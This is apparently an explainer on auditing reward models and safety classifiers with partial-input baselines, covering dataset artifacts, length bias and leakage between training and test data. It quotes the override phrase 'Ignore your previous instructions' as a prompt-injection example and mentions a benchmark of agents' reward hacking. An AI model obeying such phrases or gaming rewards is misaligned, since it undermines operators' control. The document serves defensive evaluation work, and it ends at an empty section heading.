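# Partial-Input Baselines for Auditing Reward Models and Safety Classifiers

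## What a partial-input baseline is, and what reward models and safety classifiers are trained on

A partial-input baseline is a predictor that receives only part of the input a task is meant to need. Researchers use it to check datasets. If a predictor that never gets the question can still guess the right answer, a good score on that dataset does not require reading the question. The check matters for reward models and safety classifiers, which developers use to control how language models behave. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model towards higher scores. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a prompt, a response or both as harmful or not. Both learn from labelled examples, so both can learn any features that happen to correlate with the labels.

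HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains conversations in which a person chose between two final replies from an AI assistant. A rule that ignores the conversation and always picks the longer reply predicts these choices slightly better than chance. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) found that the rule agrees with the person on 52.9% of the 8,552 test pairs (95% confidence interval 51.9 to 53.9), compared with 50% for random guessing. On another 8,000 pairs from the same dataset, the margin over chance shrinks to 1.8 points. Length is about the least informative part of the input one could choose, and a predictor that gets the full wording of the replies has far more information to use.

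### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which consist of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" might come with the responses "About ten minutes for a firm yolk" and "Eggs are a good source of protein". An annotator would choose the first. If the user had asked whether eggs are healthy, the same annotator would choose the second. The label is therefore supposed to depend on the prompt and the response together.

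A reward model *r* takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard training method borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write *y*⁺ for the chosen response and *y*⁻ for the rejected one. The model's probability that an annotator prefers *y*⁺ is

P(*y*⁺ ≻ *y*⁻ | *x*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

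and training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ).

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 0.05 when it leads by three. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the loss, even if that amount differs from prompt to prompt.

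A baseline that sees only the prompt must therefore give both responses in a preference pair the same score, so it can only guess which one was preferred. Any cue that helps must involve the responses. The loss also doesn't force a reward model to use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different training examples typically contain different response pairs. A model can therefore widen the score gap between the two responses in many pairs, and so lower the loss, by scoring responses without regard to the prompt. In the egg example, a model that had only learned to favour replies containing a number would rank the pair correctly.

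The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing achieves 50%, or 25% on benchmarks where the model must rank one chosen response above three rejected ones. Like the loss, pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how scores compare between prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models that differed only in their training targets. The version with the best pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, was worse at picking good responses out of a pool that spanned many prompts. A bigger problem for an audit is that pairwise accuracy counts a correct pair the same whether the model relied on length or content.

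### Prompt-harm and response-harm labels

Safety classifiers are trained on single examples, with no second response to compare. A prompt-harm label records whether the request is harmful, and a response-harm label records whether the model's response is. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" is a harmful request, but if the model declines to help, the response is harmless. A harmless prompt can also get a harmful response, as when a user asks for a scene from a heist film and the model writes one that contains working instructions for disabling a real alarm.

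Because each example stands alone, the prompt can help predict the label, whereas in a preference pair both responses share the same prompt and it cancels out. If nearly all the harmful prompts in a dataset come with harmful responses, a classifier can do well on response harm from the prompt alone. A prompt-only baseline is therefore a sensible test of response-harm labels.

Some researchers deliberately hide part of the input from the labeller. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a language model judge read only the response and assigned one of six labels, including compliance, refusal and clarification, so that the label would reflect what the response did, regardless of what the prompt was meant to elicit. A response-only baseline should do well on these labels, and doing so would not indicate a defect.

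### The hypothesis-only baselines of 2018

The method is known mainly for its use in natural language inference, a task in which a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The largest dataset at the time was the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same approach on more varied text, including fiction, letters and telephone speech.

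An earlier example comes from Story Cloze, where the task is to choose between two possible endings to a four-sentence story, much like choosing between the two responses in a preference pair. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, report that a team led by Roy Schwartz achieved the best result on it in 2017 with a linear classifier that ignored the story and used features of the endings' writing style.

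Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText on SNLI's hypotheses alone. fastText is a simple off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and it did better than guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets.

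Many of the labels could be predicted from individual words. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word, the share of its occurrences that fall under each label. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted in SNLI were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Tall", "because" and "birthday" were associated with neutral, and "instrument" and "least" with entailment. Hypothesis length also differed by label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

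The writing task explains most of this. A worker who has to write three sentences per caption quickly soon finds formulas. For a sentence that must be true, the worker makes the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or "two" to "at least one". For one that might be true, the worker adds a purpose or a detail that the caption does not mention. For a false one, the worker negates something or says that the people are asleep, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. The instructions also seem to have contributed. Their worked example had the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment. The neutral hypothesis in the example added the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became typical of neutral hypotheses.

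Each label can still be correct. "The woman is asleep" does contradict "The woman is riding a horse". The problem is the distribution, because sleeping people hardly ever appear under the other two labels.

Ungrammatical sentences can also give away a label. Researchers built FN+, one of the ten datasets, by automatically swapping words for supposed paraphrases. Few common words in it pointed strongly to a label, yet the baseline still beat always guessing the most common label by 3.6 points. In a sample that Poliak and colleagues read by hand, 88% of the hypotheses their model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Bad substitutions had produced the ungrammatical sentences. On four other datasets, the baseline did not beat guessing the most common label. However, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020)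 warn in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such methods, that a near-chance result does not prove a dataset is free of cues.

### The same artifacts in machine-written data

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether the problem disappears when language models write the hypotheses instead of hurried crowd workers. They gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each set: Naive Bayes, which uses only individual words, and BERT, a pretrained neural language model. The accuracies below are for classifiers trained and tested on hypotheses from the same writer.

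| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

The machine-written hypotheses were much easier to classify without the premise. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. Careless labelling cannot explain this, because GPT-4 followed the instructions well. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, more than for any other source, including the crowd workers. GPT-4 also seems to have repeated the crowd workers, since a BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but 72% on new human ones.

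Language models now write much of the material in preference and safety datasets, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback among the usual sources of preference labels. The 2024 result does not show that those datasets contain equally strong cues, because choosing between two finished responses differs from writing a sentence to fit a label. The closest parallel is probably safety data made by asking a model to write, say, a harmful request and a harmless one, since the model there also knows the label before writing.

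### Three claims to keep apart

A baseline that beats chance is evidence that the dataset contains a cue. People often also claim that models use the cue and that this is a fault, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

To look for evidence that full-input models use artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and examples that it got wrong (hard), then ran existing full-input models on both. The strongest model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap does suggest some reliance, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, and the 72.7% score is difficult to explain unless the model also used the premise.

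Changing a cue and measuring how the model's output changes is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) found ten surface patterns in MultiNLI that predict a label. They had a language model edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how far a trained classifier's prediction moved. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, depended on six. Neither model depended on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by about ten. So a model may not use a cue even if the cue strongly predicts the label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava also found many cues in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but they tested no reward models there, so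 this result shows only that the cues exist.

Whether using a cue is a fault depends on what the label was meant to record. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues had one of its best results on SPR, a dataset about the properties of participants in an event, where it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a system with the full input. Much of that accuracy came from the meanings of words. The model could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false without a premise. Poliak and colleagues describe this as a different category of bias and not strictly wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because praise is what the label measures.

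Length in preference data is harder to interpret. A reply may be longer because it covers everything the user asked about or because it is padded, and an annotator may prefer it for either reason. A reward model is right to favour length only in the first case, but the accuracy of a length-only baseline is the same in both.

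## Choosing what to withhold, and saying beforehand what the result would mean

A length-only baseline scores the same whether annotators rewarded padding or complete answers, so an auditor who has already seen the score can explain it either way. It is better to decide before the run how well each part of the input should predict the label if the labels are correct and the collection process added no cues.

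The table below gives default answers. "Suffice" means a careful person could usually give the correct label from the slice alone. "Help" means labels based on the slice should be more accurate than guesses, though many would remain uncertain. "Useless" means they should be no more accurate than guesses. Length, formatting and opening words refer to the text being judged, which is the prompt for prompt-harm labels and the response for the others.

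| Slice | Preference pair | Rating of one response | Prompt harm | Response harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Help | Help | Useless | Help slightly |
| Formatting | Help slightly | Help slightly | Useless | Help slightly |
| Opening words | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Refusal phrase in the response | Help | Help | Help | Help a lot |
| Response only | Help | Help | Help | Suffice for most responses |
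| Prompt only | Useless | Help in some datasets | Suffice | Help |
| Prompt plus response length | Help more than length alone | Help | Suffice | Help |

Several cells follow from how models refuse. Refusals tend to be short and open with stock phrases, and they seldom contain lists, so length and formatting should predict response harm a little. Models also refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so a refusal is evidence about the prompt too. In a preference pair, a refusal should lose if the request was harmless and may win if it was harmful, so a stock refusal phrase should help a baseline more when the baseline is also given the prompt.

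### Why the prompt alone cannot rank two responses

Take any reward model *r* and add to it any function *c* of the prompt, giving *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*). For two responses to the same prompt,

*r*′(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*′(*x*, *y*₂) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so every within-prompt comparison is unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two such rewards as equivalent for this reason. A prompt-only baseline is the special case in which *r* is zero, so it gives each response in a pair a probability of one half of being preferred.

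A classifier that reads only the prompt and answers "first" or "second" does no better than chance if a coin flip decided the order of the responses. The prompt-only cell is therefore a useful check on the code. If its accuracy is reliably above or below 50%, the order was not random or the scoring code is mishandling ties.

The prompt term *c*(*x*) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. The reward difference then includes *c*(*x*₁) − *c*(*x*₂), so a prompt-only baseline can beat chance.

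Ratings of single responses involve no subtraction, so if every response to a badly worded prompt gets a low rating, a baseline can learn to predict low ratings for badly worded prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A predictor that returned each prompt's average score would appear very accurate on such data but could not choose between two responses to the same prompt. GPT-5, acting as a judge, had a milder version of this problem. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

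Not every set of ratings has this structure. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the between-prompt share at 0.26 for the human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset and near zero in HelpSteer2, where a prompt-only baseline should have almost nothing to learn.

### Where the prompt matters together with length

The prompt alone is useless for predicting which response in a pair is preferred, but it can make another slice much more predictive. In a dataset where half the prompts ask for a quick fact and half ask for a thorough explanation, annotators might always choose the shorter response for quick facts and the longer one for explanations. Always picking the longer response would then get 50%, as would a baseline that sees only the prompt, but a baseline that sees both the prompt and the response lengths would get 100%.

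A baseline that sees both the prompt and the response's length can use the score *w*(*x*) · ℓ(*y*), where ℓ is the length and *w*(*x*) is positive for prompts that ask for explanations and negative for those that ask for quick facts. The difference within a pair is *w*(*x*) · (ℓ(*y*₁) − ℓ(*y*₂)), so the prompt's contribution does not cancel. An auditor who ran only a length baseline would conclude that length had no bearing on these labels, even though it determined all of them.

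Some evidence of this comes from real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods of removing length's influence from reward models. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive prompts, where annotators favour the longer response, so they evidently removed some useful information.

A prompt can also reverse a preference. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) paired responses that had failed one prompt with new prompts that they satisfied. Annotators saw 200 of the new prompts, each with both responses from the original pair in random order and no sign of which had failed before. They preferred the formerly failing response in 99.0% of cases and judged 91.0% of the new prompts to be natural requests. A response-only baseline cannot be right about such a pair under both prompts. But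 ordinary preference datasets contain few such reversals, so a response-only baseline may still do well on them.

### The best possible prompt-only accuracy on response harm

Write *p*(*x*) for P(harm | *x*), the probability that a response to prompt *x* is harmful. A prompt-only baseline must give one answer for all the responses to a prompt. "Harmful" is right with probability *p*(*x*) and "harmless" with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), so the best choice is whichever is more common:

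best prompt-only accuracy = average over prompts of max( *p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*) ).

Prompts with more responses count for more in the average.

Suppose an invented dataset has 100 prompts with two responses each. If every prompt has one harmful and one harmless response, *p*(*x*) is one half everywhere and the best prompt-only accuracy is 50%. If instead 45 prompts have two harmful responses, 45 have two harmless ones, and 10 have one of each, the total number of harmful responses is the same, but the best prompt-only accuracy rises to (90 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 95%. Always answering "harmful" gets 50% in both versions, and every label can be correct in both. But training on the second version puts much less pressure on a guard model to use the response.

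The formula is informative only if prompts have several responses each. With one response per prompt, every observed *p*(*x*) is 0 or 1, so the formula gives 100% for any dataset. A real baseline will usually fall short of the limit because it has to estimate *p*(*x*) for new prompts from their wording.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model label the replies. Only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. At least one model replied harmfully to 509 of the prompts, exactly one did so for 159, and all seven did so for 18. Based on these counts, the best possible accuracy for a classifier that sees only the prompt is between 97.2% and 98.4%, but always answering "harmless" already gets 96.3%.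 AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives a clearer comparison because a random scorer would get only about 0.04.

### Legitimate signal and artifacts

Part of the input can predict the label without anything being wrong, because some text is harmful whatever the user asked. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced a guard model of the same name, told annotators to mark a response as harmful if it included, for example, hate speech, encouragement of illegal activity or someone's private information. Under that rule, a response-only baseline should perform almost as well as a full-input model, except on replies such as "Yes, that dose is safe", which nobody can judge without the question.

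Refusals are usually harmless, and some labelling rules count them as safe by definition. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, told its language model judges to label an answer safe if it refused to help, was incoherent or was repetitive. Refusals are rarely labelled harmful in other datasets either. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counted 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the training set WildGuardMix, none of them labelled harmful. In GR-Train, another training set, 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A classifier should learn that declining to help is harmless, but not that the phrase "I'm sorry, but" is harmless, because a response can open with an apology and then give the instructions.

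Longer answers are sometimes better, too. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but its limitations section acknowledges that people typically rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for long answers.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes these cases in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to an example would produce the label. In a film review, the director's name is neither. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, because its effect depends on the surrounding words. A model that ignored it would perform worse. Length can behave like the director's name when the extra words are filler, or like "not"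 when they supply a missing step.

An auditor cannot tell these cases apart by looking at correlations alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines food reviews by people who mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, even though swapping the dish would not change the verdict. Conversely, "isn't" can reverse a verdict but predict nothing if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Length behaved the same way in the invented dataset of quick facts and explanations. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of a spurious correlation works without knowledge of the task.

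A strong baseline may reconstruct what the auditor withheld. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models multiple-choice answer options without the questions. GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions, well above random guessing. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or guessed the question. Among the ARC answers that relied on a guessed question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

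Responses can reveal the prompt in the same way. "About ten minutes for a firm yolk" leaves little doubt that the user asked how long to boil an egg. A large language model given only the responses may therefore be able to infer much of the prompt, which a baseline given only their word counts cannot do.

### A statement of intended dependence

Auditors should write these judgements down before anyone runs a baseline. One proposal is a short statement of intended dependence, which would quote the labelling rule, list the slices, and give the expected result for each slice, the reason for expecting it, and what the auditor will do if the result is different. For a response-harm dataset with several responses per prompt, the auditor might predict that the response alone will come close to the full-input model, that the prompt alone will stay below 75%, and that length will add at most three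 points over always guessing the most common label, because refusals are short. The statement might add that if length adds more, the auditor will repeat the test without refusals.

Auditors need to quote the labelling rule because the same label can stand for different rules. Mishra and colleagues took their "malicious" prompts from three sources. In one, "malicious" means a harmful instruction; in the other two, it means a prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions. The phrase "Ignore your previous instructions" is almost conclusive evidence of injection but only weak evidence of harm.

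How to interpret a baseline's score also depends on what the labels are for. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. A logistic regression given only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.8 on weighted F1, while a fine-tuned model given the text, video frames and audio scored 66.8. The small gap is a serious problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a judge can check a description against a video, but not if the aim is to learn which models write descriptions that people like, since some models probably do write better ones. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that human preferences are purely stylistic, and they warn that removing style may remove real differences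 in quality.

A model's score can be compared with how well people do when given the same partial input. In *VQA* (2015), which introduced a dataset of questions about images, people answered 40.81% of the questions about real photographs correctly without seeing the image and 83.30% with it. A question-only model could therefore score 40% without relying on a hidden cue.

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported that people who could not see the image answered 7.86% of questions about it correctly, while the best question-only model answered 17.15% correctly. A baseline that beats people given the same partial input has probably learned something specific to the dataset, though that may just be which answers are common. Letting people study some labelled examples first would make the comparison fairer.

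The nearest precedent for harm labels is *Toxicity Detection* (2020), in which one group of crowd workers labelled online comments without context and another group also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. The context affected their decisions. In early trials, workers who were shown more of the discussion tended to ignore it completely, so the researchers added a question about the previous comment to make sure they read it. The equivalent comparison for preference pairs and response-harm labels is a proposal. One group would see only the responses and another the full input, and the auditor would report how often each group agreed with the labels, alongside the baseline's accuracy.

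### Training on a slice, withholding input and editing a cue

Training a baseline on part of each input gives evidence only about the data, namely that this part contains at least as much information about the label as the baseline extracted.

A withholding test takes a model trained on complete inputs and removes or replaces part of the input at test time. The result describes that model, and it is hard to interpret because the model was not trained on such input. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on the same prompts and responses, then withheld the responses. Four of the classifiers reached an AUPRC between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama Guard, which had been the best of the five with the full input, dropped to 0.05, close to random. All five had the same training data, so scores this different cannot measure how well the prompts predict the labels. Mishra and colleagues note that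 a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better.

Replacing the withheld part of an input keeps the input looking more normal than deleting it does, although a response paired with the wrong prompt is still unusual. Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts with others from the dataset and scored the responses with a trained reward model. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the model was mostly scoring the responses.

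A cue edit avoids this problem because it changes only the cue and leaves the input complete. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, rewrote responses in different styles while trying to keep their meaning. These rewrites lowered reward models' confidence in their preferences by more, and more often, than adding noise to the prompt did.

Whether an edit should change a model's output depends on which features the model is meant to use. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the edit should not change the prediction, from sensitivity tests, in which a minimal edit should flip it. Padding a response is an invariance test, and a reward model fails it by raising the score. Deleting a step that the user asked for also changes the response's length, but here the score should fall, and a model fails if its score stays the same.

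## Training and scoring the baseline

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The auditor chooses part of the input, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. To interpret the score, the auditor compares it with the scores from guessing and from a full-input model. On SNLI, a BERT-based classifier got 88.28% of examples right with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Guessing the most common label gets about 34%, so the hypothesis alone gave about two thirds of the full-input model's gain over guessing.

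"From scratch" means that the baseline must not have learned the task from complete examples. It can start from a general pretrained language model, but not from a finished guard model with the response blanked out, which would be a withholding test.

For preference pairs, the baseline has to turn two responses into one prediction. Let *f*(*y*) be a list of measurements of response *y*, such as its word count and number of bullet points, and let *w* be a list of weights to learn. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

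P(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₂) = σ( *w* · ( *f*(*y*₁) − *f*(*y*₂) ) ),

which is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses, with no constant term. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to one and the baseline cannot favour whichever response comes first. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses this design to predict which of two headlines got more clicks.

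### From a one-line rule to a fine-tuned language model

Auditors should try several predictors on the same slice, starting with the simplest. A one-line rule such as "pick the longer response" needs no training, so it cannot overfit. If it beats chance, almost any model could learn the cue it uses.

Such rules can score very well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied a task in which a method is given the record of an AI agent's failed run and must identify the step where failure became unavoidable. On three sets of runs in a benchmark they built, always choosing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge given the whole record did worse on all three. The labelling convention explains these results. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, so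 no step had made failure unavoidable, and the label defaulted to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the 38 failures in which replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the best positional rule scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

The next simplest predictor after one-line rules is logistic regression on a few counts. The headline study used seven features: second-person words, first-person words, question marks, digits, negation, length and emphasis. For HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, computed response length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the similarity between prompt and response. Only the first three belong in a response-only baseline, since the similarity score depends on the prompt. If the regression succeeds where each one-line rule fails, it is combining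 several weak cues, and its weights show which ones matter.

Picking the longer response and logistic regression on word count can both miss a preference for a particular length. Suppose annotators prefer responses of about 150 words, and half the pairs offer 50 words against 150 while the other half offer 150 against 400. Picking the longer response is right 50% of the time. Logistic regression on word count does no better, because its single weight can only favour longer responses or shorter ones. If the auditor sorts lengths into bands and gives each band its own weight, the regression is right 100% of the time.

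A third option is to use the words themselves. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word or short phrase occurs in it, with less weight on those that occur in many texts, and a logistic regression on these numbers learns which wording goes with which label. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, TF-IDF with logistic regression had a macro-averaged score of 0.868 on validation data, compared with 0.911 for the fine-tuned language model. On a test set from a different source, the scores were 0.462 and 0.496. The regression used the same texts as the language model but lost nearly all the word order, so vocabulary was enough to achieve most of the larger model's performance on these labels. Sometimes a few words are enough. Proebsting and Poliak also trained Naive Bayes classifiers on only the 1 to 50 most informative words in each set of hypotheses, and found the machine-written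 sets far easier to classify this way than the crowd workers' set.

A fine-tuned language model can also learn from word order, grammar and tone. On the crowd workers' hypotheses, BERT's accuracy was eight points higher than that of Naive Bayes, a gap that an auditor who tested only single words would have missed. But a fine-tuned model's success is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have found an artifact, recognised a response that is good under almost any prompt, or inferred the missing prompt. If a word-count model scores as well, there is little reason to suppose that the fine-tuned model reconstructs prompts.

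A near-chance score rules out only the cues that the predictor could have learned. The auditor also has to think of a feature before counting it, although Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract readable features from preference data automatically.

### Keeping related examples on the same side of the split

A suspiciously high score often comes from a bug in the code. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports one in the public code for LoRe, an earlier preference-modelling method. A preprocessing step left a formatting difference between the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, so a model could separate them without learning anything about preference. After corrections, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. A baseline given only the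 formatting would have exposed the bug.

When a prompt has several responses, random splitting can put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has seven responses per prompt and the auditor sends a random 20% of the rows to the test set. For any test row, the chance that the other six responses to its prompt also land in the test set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every test prompt will also appear in training, where a prompt-only baseline can memorize how the other responses were labelled. Assigning all of a prompt's responses to either training or testing prevents this. Mishra and colleagues did so with their seven-model dataset, using 5,000 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

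Preference data has the same problem with responses. If an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If a response wins two of its pairs in the training data, a baseline trained on them can predict the result of the third fairly well, whatever the response's length or wording.

A careful split can still fail if near-duplicates end up on both sides. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of reward hacking by AI agents, lists near-duplicates among the ways test information leaks into training and notes that string matching does not catch them. "Write a poem about my cat" and "Write a short poem about my dog" share few long strings, but probably draw similar responses and similar labels. Matching can also flag unrelated texts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that flagged preference data sharing any 13-word sequence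 with a benchmark prompt, and about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. False alarms do little harm to an audit if the auditor uses matches only to keep similar prompts on the same side of the split and deletes nothing.

The auditor should also control for response order, because many preference datasets store the chosen response first, and a classifier that receives both responses in stored order will learn to answer "first". The auditor can randomise the order, or mirror the data by including every pair in both orders, as the headline study did for training. In a mirrored test set, always answering "first" scores exactly 50%. Both copies of a pair must stay on the same side of the split and count as one observation, since copying a pair adds no evidence. Pairs that tie on the slice, such as two responses of equal length, should count as half right.

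### Holding out sources and generating models

Safety datasets often combine several older collections, so an example's origin can be a cue to its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 collections and trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one) of 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and trained on the rest, the area fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

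Fomin merged two of the collections for this test, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. Based on the class shares Fomin lists, always choosing the more common label in a prompt's collection would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "benign". The source name is therefore worth testing as an input by itself. The model isn't given the name, but it may be able to infer the source from the prompt, since a classifier identified the collection from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

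One-sided collections do not explain the whole drop, which was still 12.5 points among five collections that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin also removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular collections, but the overall score changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that those features caused the gap.

An audit should report the baseline's score on both an ordinary split, which shows whether the dataset contains a cue, and a held-out source, which shows whether the cue also works elsewhere. A low score on the held-out source does not show that the dataset is free of cues, because a reward model or guard model trained on the same mixture can learn the same source-specific cues as the baseline.

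The same applies to the language models that wrote the responses. Proebsting and Poliak's BERT classifier, trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, scored 96% on new hypotheses from GPT-4 but 73% on Llama-2's, 68% on Mistral's and 65% on the crowd workers'. Guessing would score about a third, so the classifier learned some patterns common to every writer, but the lower scores on the other writers suggest it also learned patterns specific to GPT-4. In a preference dataset where one model wrote most of the chosen responses, a response-only baseline may simply learn to recognise that model. Testing on pairs from models absent from training would show how much of the score depends on this.

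### Tuning and confidence intervals

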